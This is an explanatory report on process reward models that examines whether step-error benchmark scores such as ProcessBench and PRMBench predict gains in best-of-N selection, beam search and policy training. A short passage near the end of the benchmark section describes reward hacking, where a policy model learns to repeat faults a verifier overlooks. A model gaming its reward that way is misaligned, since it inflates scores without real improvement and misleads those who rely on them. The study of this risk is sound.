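# How well step-error benchmark scores predict gains in language-model reasoning

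## Process reward models, their tests and their uses

A process reward model (PRM), usually a retrained language model, gives each step of a worked solution a numerical score. Developers use these scores to get better answers from a second language model, mostly in mathematics, where a computer can easily check a final answer but not the reasoning behind it. Since late 2024, they have also been able to test PRMs on benchmarks, which are collections of solutions whose wrong steps are already known. A PRM that finds more of the wrong steps gets a higher benchmark score, but only experiments can show whether it also leads to better answers.

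### A worked example

A school buys 8 boxes of 15 pencils. It gives 45 pencils to one class and shares the rest equally among five other classes. How many pencils does each of the five get? The answer is 15. Suppose a language model writes this solution instead:

| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 8 boxes with 15 pencils in each. | 0.99 |
| 2 | 8 × 15 = 120, so the school has 120 pencils. | 0.98 |
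| 3 | 120 − 45 = 85, so 85 pencils are left. | 0.04 |
| 4 | 85 ÷ 5 = 17. | 0.71 |
| 5 | Each of the five classes gets 17 pencils. | 0.35 |

The third step is wrong because 75 pencils are left. The scores are invented, but they have the usual form. Each step gets a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the step is correct. The PRM produces all five scores in one pass over the whole solution.

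The download page for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows the model's scores for a four-step solution to a puzzle. The puzzle concerns 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, six of which the neighbours paint white. The second step wrongly counts 18 flamingos as still pink, when there are 12. The four steps score 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0. The PRM thus gave the mistaken step a low score but gave 1.0 to the last step, which states a wrong answer, presumably because the subtraction in that step is correct.

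An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. For the pencils it might output 0.05, meaning that the final answer is probably wrong, but the score doesn't show where the error began. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many such models compute a probability at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the user then reduces them to one number. But all of those probabilities concern the final answer. Developers train the model on whether that answer is right, so a faulty step counts as good if the solution still reaches the right answer.

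A step-error benchmark is a test set of solutions with labelled wrong steps. The best known is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to school and competition problems, labelled by human experts. The task is to give the position of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. For the pencil solution, the right response is 2. Zheng and colleagues restrict the task to the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, 85 ÷ 5 is 17, but 85 is the wrong number to divide.

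The other main suite is PRMBench (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels and covers several kinds of fault, including merely redundant steps. Both suites use a headline score that balances errors found against false alarms.

### What the step scores decide

All of this work involves a policy model, which is the language model that writes the solutions, and a verifier, which is the model that judges them. The verifier can be a PRM, an outcome reward model or an ordinary language model prompted to judge. One model can serve as more than one of these kinds of verifier. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a prompted model to rate single actions in some experiments and complete solutions in others.

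Developers put verifiers to three uses, and the scores control a different decision in each.

**Best-of-N.** The policy model writes N complete solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so an aggregation rule must first turn the step scores into a single score for the solution, for instance by taking their product, the lowest or the last. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. The flamingo solution scores 0.19 by its lowest step and 1.0 by its last.

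Researchers usually report best-of-N accuracy alongside majority-vote accuracy and pass@N. Majority voting chooses the most common final answer among the N solutions. It needs no verifier, so a verifier that cannot beat it adds nothing. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct. It is the upper limit on best-of-N accuracy, because a verifier can only choose among solutions the policy model wrote.

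**Beam search.** Here the verifier steps in before the solutions are finished. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. The policy model writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores each of them.
3. The system keeps the top N/M and drops the others.
4. The policy model writes M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and the procedure returns to scoring.

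With N = 16 and M = 4, four partial solutions survive each round. In the pencil problem, some candidates for the third step would give 75 and others 85, and a good PRM would keep the second group out of the top four before the search used computing time to finish them. The sizes vary between studies. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports searches that also keep four partial solutions but try up to twelve continuations of each, so the PRM ranks up to 48 candidates at a time.

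In beam search, the PRM's scores determine which lines of reasoning continue, so some scoring mistakes do more harm than in best-of-N. If the PRM gives a low score to a sound but unusual second step, the search drops that line and chooses its final answer from continuations of the others.

**Policy training.** Unlike the first two uses, policy training changes the policy model. The verifier's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The scores therefore determine which reasoning habits the policy model acquires, and those habits remain after the verifier is no longer used.

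*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. It rewarded the policy model, Mistral-7B, after every step, whereas training with an outcome reward model usually gives a single reward at the end of the solution. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With an outcome reward model, Mistral-7B reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step scores can also be combined with a judgement of the whole solution. One variant in *ScalePRM* (2025) gives that judgement a weight of 0.8 in the training signal and the step scores a weight of 0.2.

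### Where the training labels come from

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps are already labelled. The labels come from three main sources, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists many projects that mix them.

The first large collection of step labels came from human annotators. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark the steps of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. They published about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K. These labels are costly, and harder problems need more skilled annotators.

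The project by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI is the usual starting point for the field, though an earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 had found little difference in final accuracy between step-level and answer-level feedback on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues found a clear difference, using a policy model based on GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. On 500 problems from MATH, best-of-N selection with their PRM solved 78.2%. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote.

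Monte Carlo labeling replaces the annotators with a language model that finishes the solution several times from a given step. A program then compares the final answers with the known one. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step. If seven of the eight completions from step 2 of the pencil solution reach 15, the "soft" label for that step is 7/8, and the "hard" label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded. Both labels measure a step's potential to lead to the correct answer, which does not always match whether the step itself is correct. They also still depend on known final answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes in its survey of training methods.

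The remaining source is a language model used as a judge. Developers give a capable general model the problem and the solution and ask it which steps are correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on about 860,000 samples in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The judge can work without a known answer, as in *ScalePRM*, but the PRM then learns the judge's errors.

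### Why a predictive benchmark would save money

The most direct way for a developer to find out which of ten PRMs is best for a given system is to try all ten in it, but this is often expensive.

For best-of-N, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of their 500 test problems, or 930,000 in all. Wang and colleagues generated 256 per problem with each policy model, or 128,000 for 500 problems. ProcessBench, by comparison, consists of 3,400 existing solutions, and a PRM needs one pass over each. Once the policy model has generated solutions for best-of-N, any number of verifiers can score them. Beam search has to generate new text for each verifier, because the verifier's scores determine which partial solutions are continued, and policy training needs a new run for each verifier.

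Those runs can be very large. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of how results grow with computing power, describes a single training run of 100,000 GPU-hours and used more than 400,000 in total. Most comparisons of verifiers are much smaller, but the computing time still multiplies with the number of verifiers compared. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) considered the same problem for reward models trained on human preferences between chatbot answers. They called the full training pipeline the gold standard and "prohibitively expensive", and set out to build cheaper tests to predict its result.

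Benchmark runs also cost money, especially when the verifier is a reasoning model that writes at length before giving a verdict. To save money, Song and colleagues ran two such models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on only 394 of their 6,216 cases. Still, a benchmark run costs so much less than a training run that even a moderately reliable benchmark would be worth having, if only to cut ten candidates down to three.

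There is also a scientific reason for a separate test. Zheng and colleagues point out that best-of-N accuracy depends heavily on the model that wrote the solutions and does not show in detail how well a PRM judges steps. This is a good argument for measuring step errors directly, but it does not establish that the resulting score predicts anything about best-of-N, beam search or training.

### The question

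The question is whether a set of verifiers ranks in the same order by benchmark score as by downstream gain when the policy model, the problems, the way the verifiers are used and the budget (*N*, for example) are all held fixed. Each verifier *i* has a benchmark score *b*ᵢ and a downstream gain *g*ᵢ, which is the accuracy of the system with that verifier minus the accuracy of a baseline without one.

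The question is whether benchmark scores put verifiers in the same order as their accuracy gains do. Order matters because a developer has to choose between verifiers, and because the two scales have no common unit, so ten points on ProcessBench need not equal ten points of accuracy. Order is also easier to compare across studies. Some measure gains against majority vote and others against a single solution from the policy model, which changes the size of every gain. Within one set-up, however, the same baseline is subtracted from each verifier's accuracy, so the order stays the same.

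The usual summary is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the same items. Suppose four verifiers have benchmark scores of 75, 68, 60 and 41, and gains of 3.0, 3.4, 1.2 and 0.5 points. The two orders differ only in the top pair, and Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is 0.8. A developer who picks the verifier with the best benchmark score still gets only the second-largest gain, even though the correlation looks high. With so few verifiers, one more swap would also change the correlation a lot.

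Researchers ask the same question about other kinds of verifier. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 general-purpose reward models on a new benchmark and studied how its scores relate to results in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. *PRIME* (2026), a mathematics and engineering benchmark for verifiers that check the derivation as well as the answer, includes an experiment that uses several of those verifiers to supply the reward in policy training. For PRMs, the question has three versions, one for each use, and a good correlation in one does not guarantee a good correlation in the others. Best-of-N requires a verifier that can rank finished solutions, and beam search requires one that can rank partial solutions. In policy training, the scores have to stay reliable as the policy model is trained to write text that raises them.

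## How ProcessBench, PRMBench and similar suites score a verifier

ProcessBench and PRMBench each summarize a verifier's performance in one overall score. They use different solutions, labels and formulas, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### The solutions in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from four public test sets. GSM8K supplies 400 cases, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH supply 1,000 each, with difficulty rising to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. These models divide their text into steps very differently, so the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to re-split every solution into steps of comparable size.

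ProcessBench started from equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution, with a reference solution at hand. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. About 30% of solutions were discarded because no three annotators agreed. The remaining solutions have more reliable labels, but they are probably also easier to judge than those a verifier meets in use. Even among these, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K ones.

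| Subset | Fully correct solutions | Erroneous solutions | Erroneous solutions with a right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 | 207 | 7 |
| MATH | 406 | 594 | 94 |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 661 | 161 |
| Omni-MATH | 241 | 759 | 259 |

The last column matters for predicting downstream gains because best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer. Rejecting a solution that has a faulty step but a correct answer raises a verifier's ProcessBench score, but it doesn't improve best-of-N accuracy and may even lower it. About a third of the erroneous solutions on Omni-MATH still reach the correct answer, compared with only 3% on GSM8K. On hard problems, benchmark score and downstream gain could therefore diverge even for a verifier that judges every step correctly.

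### The ProcessBench F1

Let *e* be the verifier's accuracy on erroneous solutions, where only the exact position of the first wrong step counts, and *c* its accuracy on fully correct ones. The score for a subset is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*)

PRMBench uses "F1" in its usual machine-learning sense, a combination of precision and recall. ProcessBench's headline figure is the plain average of its four subset scores, so the 400 GSM8K cases count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

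Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K, a set of human step labels. On Omni-MATH, the model located the first error in 29.8% of the erroneous solutions and accepted 86.3% of the correct ones. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / 116.1 = 44.3, while their ordinary average is 58.1.

The gap between F1 and the ordinary average widens as the two accuracies move apart. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 of 7.7 on the same subset for a Qwen-based PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. Accuracies of 4.0% on erroneous solutions and 95.0% on correct ones give this F1, though their ordinary average is 49.5. A verifier that flags every solution or none scores 0, and one that flags nearly every solution scores close to 0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to act as a judge, located 32.0% of the Omni-MATH errors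 but accepted only 0.8% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 1.6.

The lower of the two accuracies thus largely determines the score, and for most PRMs that is the accuracy on erroneous solutions. Ten more points of accuracy on erroneous solutions would raise the F1 of the PRM trained on PRM800K from 44.3 to 54.5, whereas ten more points on correct solutions would raise it only to 45.5.

Verifiers with the same F1 can behave differently. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both score 46.7, but Llama-3.3 wrongly flags 5.9% of the correct solutions and Llama-3.1 flags 30.1%. Llama-3.1 offsets this in its F1 by locating a few more errors. In a beam search, a false alarm can end a sound line of reasoning, so we would expect Llama-3.3 to do less damage.

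A verifier that misses the first error in a solution may still have flagged another step. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, analysed a PRM that was given only the problem and the steps so far. It located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong position in 37.6% and flagged no error in 13.2%. ProcessBench scores the last two outcomes the same, but they differ greatly for best-of-N, because a low score on the wrong step can still lower a bad solution's rank.

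### PRMBench and its altered solutions

ProcessBench uses errors that models made on their own. To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues instead took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, which is also common training data for PRMs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a specified fault. The suite has nine categories in three groups.

| Group | Category | Content of the cases |
|---|---|---|
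| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that the solution does not need |
| | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts |
| | Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other |
| | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here |
| | Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence |
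| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise |
| | Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks right |
| | Multi-solution consistency | Correct solutions by different routes, with no fault |

PRMBench's multi-solution category has 165 cases, and each of the others has at least 750. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the suite and found more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. If that sample is typical, up to about 500 of the 6,216 cases could contain a faulty alteration.

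About a quarter of the cases are in the simplicity group, and their relevance to downstream gains is doubtful because a redundant step wastes computation but leaves the answer unchanged. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest open PRMs, averages 73.9 on the soundness group but scores 50.4 on non-redundancy, about the same as random guessing on the whole suite. This weakness lowers its benchmark score but need not reduce its best-of-N accuracy.

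### PRMScore and the bias towards "correct"

On PRMBench the verifier must judge every step, including those after the first error. The headline score combines two F1 values:

PRMScore = *w*₁ × F1 on wrong steps + *w*₂ × F1 on correct steps

Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. Song and colleagues write that they designed the weights to separate the models as much as possible. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a medical successor to the suite, gives both weights as one half and attributes the same definition to PRMBench.

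Equal weights reproduce the published scores. The average PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so 1,000 steps contain about 157 wrong ones. The table applies the published accuracies of the open PRM ReasonEval-7B and of GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, to these 1,000 steps.

| | ReasonEval-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 33 | 91 |
| Wrong steps missed | 124 | 66 |
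| Correct steps flagged | 38 | 144 |
| Correct steps accepted | 805 | 699 |
| F1 on wrong steps | 29.2 | 46.6 |
| F1 on correct steps | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| PRMScore | 60.0 | 66.8 |

ReasonEval-7B misses almost four out of five wrong steps but still scores 60 on PRMBench, because most steps are correct and it accepts nearly all of the correct ones. A verifier that accepted every step would score about 46 on PRMBench and 0 on ProcessBench. This is one reason PRMBench scores fall in a narrower range. The open PRMs that Song and colleagues tested score from 47.0 to 68.2, whereas open PRMs on ProcessBench score from below 30 to almost 80.

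Song and colleagues found the same bias towards judging steps correct in several PRMs. The open PRM RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B classified 95.0% of correct steps accurately but only 13.0% of wrong ones. The bias is easy to see in the multi-solution category, where a lenient verifier scores well because there are no wrong steps. The same PRM scores 99.8 in that category and 54.2 overall.

### From a score to a verdict

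ProcessBench and PRMBench both require a yes or no for each step, so someone has to choose a threshold score below which a step counts as wrong.

One PRMBench case shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. The problem asks for a product of four terms containing cosines. GPT-4o inserted a detour through a formula for the sum of sines, and the labels mark steps 8 to 15 of the 16 as wrong. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored steps 1 to 7 between 0.77 and 0.88, steps 8 to 14 between 0.64 and 0.79, step 15 at 0.36 and step 16 at 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM first flags step 15 and misjudges eight steps. Raising the threshold to 0.76 makes it flag step 8 first, in line with the labels, and reduces the misjudged steps to three.

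For PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers, researchers generally read off the predicted class, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Other PRMs produce scores with no natural cut-off. ProcessBench includes two of these, from the company Skywork. Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each its highest F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four subsets. In an appendix they also report the result with the best threshold for each subset:

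| PRM | Subset | F1, GSM8K threshold | F1, best threshold | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | MATH | 53.6 | 54.4 | 69.2% → 70.9% |
| | OlympiadBench | 22.9 | 27.1 | 31.9% → 48.1% |
| | Omni-MATH | 21.0 | 23.1 | 41.9% → 58.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | MATH | 48.0 | 49.5 | 65.3% → 70.4% |
| | OlympiadBench | 19.3 | 23.1 | 26.0% → 47.5% |
| | Omni-MATH | 19.2 | 22.6 | 32.8% → 58.5% |

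Fitting the threshold to the problems raises each PRM's average F1 by only about two points but changes its behaviour a great deal. The threshold tuned on grade-school problems was far too strict for olympiad problems, and with a better one the smaller PRM accepts almost twice as many correct OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH solutions. Two points can also change a ranking, since Math-Shepherd's PRM and the two RLHFlow PRMs are adjacent in the ProcessBench results with scores of 31.5, 28.4 and 26.6.

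Later papers set the threshold in different ways. Jia and colleagues tuned it on the MATH subset and got values from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the PRM and its base model. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, went back to GSM8K but tuned both the threshold and the rule for deciding that a step is bad, such as a large enough drop in the running score. Song and colleagues gave each model its own threshold on PRMBench. Zheng, Wang and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5 for every PRM in their medical suite and tuned nothing on the test set. This seems the cleanest choice, though it puts a PRM whose scores run high or low at a disadvantage. Tuning on GSM8K or MATH uses the test labels of a subset that makes up a quarter of the final average.

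Partly for these reasons, the same PRM can have different published scores on the same suite. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report a ProcessBench average of 35.3 for ReasonEval-7B, while Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report 41.0. Song and colleagues give Skywork-PRM-7B a PRMScore of 65.1 in their main results but 36.2 in their analysis of bias, where it flags most correct steps as wrong. A stricter threshold in the second run would explain such a gap.

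Prompted language models output their verdict as text and need no threshold, but their scores depend on how researchers sample the answer. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight judgements from each open model. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 71.5 on ProcessBench with this method, but 49.1 with a single judgement generated by always choosing the most likely next token. This 22.4-point difference is much larger than the effect of any threshold adjustment in the Skywork table.

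### Two variants, and how far the suites agree

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows PRMBench's method but uses a different classification. It sorts reasoning steps into six patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking an earlier result, and defines 20 error types across them. GPT-4o inserted the errors and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the results, leaving 2,995 solutions. On a 10% sample, human annotators agreed with the filter's decisions 93.3% of the time. The score is PRMScore with equal weights.

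MedPRMBench applies the method to medicine, with 6,500 questions, 113,910 step labels and 14 error types, including missed safety checks. Each question comes with a correct and an altered chain of reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. Because the chains are paired, Zheng, Wang and colleagues can also report how often a verifier flags an error in a correct chain, and they argue that this false-alarm rate should be reported alongside the headline score. Two PRMs that they trained on the same data score 86.6 and 86.4. The lower-scoring one catches more of the wrong steps (83.0% against 75.7%) but raises false alarms on more of the correct chains (6.0% against 2.0%).

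ProcessBench and PRMBench put the same verifiers in a broadly similar order, as they would if they measured one underlying ability. The rank correlation is 0.85 for the nine mathematical PRMs whose scores Zheng, Wang and colleagues list on both. The largest difference in rank is for the PRM trained on PRM800K, which is third on ProcessBench and sixth on PRMBench.

Socratic-PRMBench agrees much less with PRMBench. Across the six PRMs they share, the rank correlation is 0.03. Math-Shepherd's PRM is last of the six on PRMBench and second on Socratic-PRMBench, while Skywork-PRM-7B goes from second to last. Much of this disagreement may come from one PRM's threshold. Li and colleagues found that Skywork-PRM-7B caught 93.0% of wrong steps but accepted only 22.7% of correct ones, which resembles the run that gave it 36.2 on PRMBench. Using 36.2 instead of 65.1 as its PRMBench score raises the correlation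 to 0.6. With six verifiers, one questionable score can determine whether two benchmarks seem to agree, and any correlation between a benchmark and downstream gains is fragile in the same way.

### Published scores and the room that is left

The following are among the highest published scores on the two main suites, with Math-Shepherd's PRM and GPT-4o for comparison.

| Verifier | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
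|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 | 68.8 (394 cases) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM that writes an analysis first | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted general model | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | PRM | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Human volunteers | – | – | 83.8 |

GPRM-14B, which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues introduced in 2026, scores nine points below the human result on PRMBench. A strong model could well beat the human result, which comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent who judged 450 cases between them. But the faulty alterations in the suite probably make a score of 100 unattainable.

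On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored about 12 points below perfect as early as 2024, and trained PRMs have continued to score lower than that. Most of the room for improvement is in the harder subsets. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 87.3 on GSM8K and 71.1 on Omni-MATH, and GPRM-14B locates the first error in 72.5% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. The comparison tables in *GPRM* still include only GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 as proprietary models, so they give little indication of how the strongest models of late 2026 would score. Those models would very likely score higher, making top verifiers harder to tell apart.

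### What the scores leave out

In all of these suites, the verifier accepts or rejects the steps of one solution at a time, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, with no threshold. Suppose a PRM's lowest step score is 0.45 for every correct solution and 0.20 for every wrong one. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags an error in every solution and gets an F1 of 0, yet ranking solutions by their lowest step score would put a correct one first whenever there was one. Conversely, a verifier may judge most solutions well but give its highest score to a wrong one, and it has more chances to do so when there are more solutions to choose from.

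MedPRMBench tested the better-scoring of the two PRMs above, at 86.6, by having it choose among 64 answers to each question from two medical datasets that the benchmark also drew on. Used alone, the PRM did worse than majority voting in five of six combinations of policy model and dataset. Using its scores to weight the votes added between 0.24 and 1.10 points in all six.

The suites are a poor guide to beam search because they label a step by whether it is correct, and a correct step can bring the solution no closer to an answer. The redundancy cases in PRMBench come closest to testing for this, but they are finished solutions with unnecessary steps added. A verifier can also read the whole solution during a benchmark run, and GPRM relies on this. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues let the PRM see the later steps, the share of errors it placed at the wrong position fell from 37.6% to 15.7%.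 In a beam search the later steps do not exist yet, so the system has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it, which takes extra computation.

Policy training creates a problem that a fixed set of solutions cannot reproduce. The models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions were not trained to score well with any of the verifiers under test, whereas policy training rewards a model for repeating a fault that the verifier reliably overlooks. Jia and colleagues call training guided by PRMs "susceptible to reward hacking", meaning that the policy can raise its reward without getting better at the task, and they leave the problem to future work. An average error rate is a poor measure of this risk. If two PRMs each miss 30% of wrong steps, but one misses them more or less at random while the other always misses the same simple trick, a policy model could exploit the second much more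 easily.

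## Rank correlation across published verifiers in best-of-N selection

There is more evidence on best-of-N than on the other two uses, because a PRM can score solutions that already exist. Several teams have each used seven to thirteen PRMs to score the same set of sampled solutions, and most of those PRMs also have a ProcessBench or PRMBench score. The rank correlations between benchmark score and best-of-N accuracy range from about zero to 0.83. Much of that variation is probably because each team compared only a few PRMs, and the accuracies of those PRMs differ little.

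### Gains and baselines

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve PRMs on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with eight solutions to each problem in four mathematics test sets. Average accuracy was 66.7% for a single solution produced by greedy decoding and 68.7% for majority voting over the eight solutions. Pass@8, the ceiling for selection, was 75.7%. Majority voting is the fairer baseline for the PRMs because it uses the same eight solutions. The best PRMs reached 70.1%, which is 3.4 points above the single solution but only 1.4 points above majority voting, or a fifth of the distance from majority voting to the ceiling. EurusPRM-Stage1, at 68.3%, beat the single solution by 1.6 points but fell 0.4 points short of majority voting.

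The selection method also matters. The medical PRM that Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested mostly did worse than majority voting when its scores alone were used to pick one of 64 solutions, but it helped a little when its scores weighted the votes. The weighted vote added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and returned the answer with the largest total.

| Policy model | Questions | Majority vote | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote |
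|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MedQA | 75.10 | 73.06 | 76.12 |
| | MedMCQA | 62.59 | 61.22 | 62.85 |
| Meerkat-8B | MedQA | 75.81 | 70.07 | 76.04 |
| | MedMCQA | 62.71 | 60.46 | 63.23 |
| UltraMedical-8B | MedQA | 78.00 | 78.79 | 79.10 |
| | MedMCQA | 66.24 | 65.67 | 66.77 |

Best-of-64 scored between 0.79 points above majority voting and 5.73 points below it. Even the gains from the weighted vote are uncertain, because only the largest, 1.10 points for UltraMedical-8B on MedQA, was statistically significant after the team corrected for six comparisons.

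A likely reason for the difference is that one badly overrated wrong solution can spoil best-of-64, whereas in the weighted vote it has to outweigh all the others. (Pass@64 says little here, because the questions have four options and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one.)

The three comparisons below all use best-of-8 without voting, so this difference does not affect them.

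### Counting pairs on PRMBench

Song and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview and scored each solution by the product of its step scores. Their main comparison covered seven PRMs and averaged accuracy over MATH and OlympiadBench. They measured correlation with Somers' D, which compares PRMs in pairs. A pair agrees if the PRM with the higher PRMScore also has the higher best-of-8 accuracy, and disagrees if it has the lower accuracy. Without ties, Somers' D is the number of agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1, like Spearman's correlation.

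Seven PRMs form 21 pairs. In the table, each row counts only the pairs with PRMs further down, so that no pair appears twice.

| PRM | PRMScore | Best-of-8 accuracy | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1 | 5 | 0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7 | 0 | 4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 73.0 | 1 | 2 |
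| MATHMinos-Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 73.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 72.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 47.0 | 74.3 | – | – |

There are 10 agreements and 11 disagreements, and (10 − 11)/21 gives the published value of −0.05. One of the disagreements depends on a tie. Song and colleagues print 54.2 for both the RLHFlow PRM and MATHMinos, but the F1 values behind the two scores average 54.25 and 54.15, which puts RLHFlow ahead. If the two counted as tied, there would be 10 agreements and 10 disagreements, and Somers' D would be zero. (The table in the paper calls the PRM only "RLHFlowPRM-8B". Its accuracies match those of the DeepSeek version in the appendix, not those of the Mistral version, which has a PRMScore of 54.4.)

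The correlation of −0.05 is too little evidence to show that step-level and answer-level evaluation are inconsistent, although Song and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. With seven PRMs, the two evaluations would have to rank at least 18 of the 21 pairs in the same order for the correlation to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate correlation.

Somers' D also changes with the test sets. The appendix adds accuracies on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Averaging accuracy over all four sets for the same seven PRMs gives 0.24, with 13 pairs agreeing and 8 disagreeing. For all thirteen PRMs in the appendix, Song and colleagues report 0.28, from 50 agreements and 28 disagreements. Removing Math-Shepherd's PRM, which has the lowest PRMScore of the thirteen but the third-highest accuracy, would raise that value to 0.45.

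Math-Shepherd's PRM may be an outlier because of its threshold. On PRMBench it accepts only 51.5% of the correct steps, which greatly lowers its PRMScore but need not hurt it in best-of-8, where only the order of the scores matters.

The accuracies of the seven PRMs have a standard deviation of 0.81 points, against 6.40 for their PRMScores. Song and colleagues count this in favour of PRMBench because it separates the PRMs better, but a benchmark can separate PRMs clearly by a skill that makes little difference to selection. The narrow spread in accuracy also makes the rank correlation less reliable, since all seven accuracies lie between 72.7 and 75.1 and small measurement errors can reorder them.

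The appendix has a similar comparison for thirteen language models prompted as judges, with a Somers' D of −0.15. To save money, it uses only 200 problems per test set, so each judge's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, larger than the standard deviation of 0.91 among the thirteen averages. The judges choose from the same solutions, so they share some of this error, but chance could still account for most of their ranking.

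The majority-vote baseline in these tables is oddly low. On MATH it is 71.8%, while the weakest of the thirteen PRMs reaches 86.6%. On OlympiadBench it is 40.3%, while the PRMs all reach at least 56.9%. But on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, majority voting is within two points of every PRM. Most likely, the program counted different ways of writing the same answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as votes for different answers. This would not affect the order of the PRMs, but their apparent gains of about 15 points or more over majority voting on MATH are not reliable.

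### Eleven PRMs in the Qwen comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team published best-of-8 accuracies and ProcessBench scores for the same eleven PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and each accuracy is an average over seven test sets. Majority voting reached 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%. The ranks in the table and the correlations after it are calculated from the published averages. PRMs with equal accuracy share the average of their ranks.

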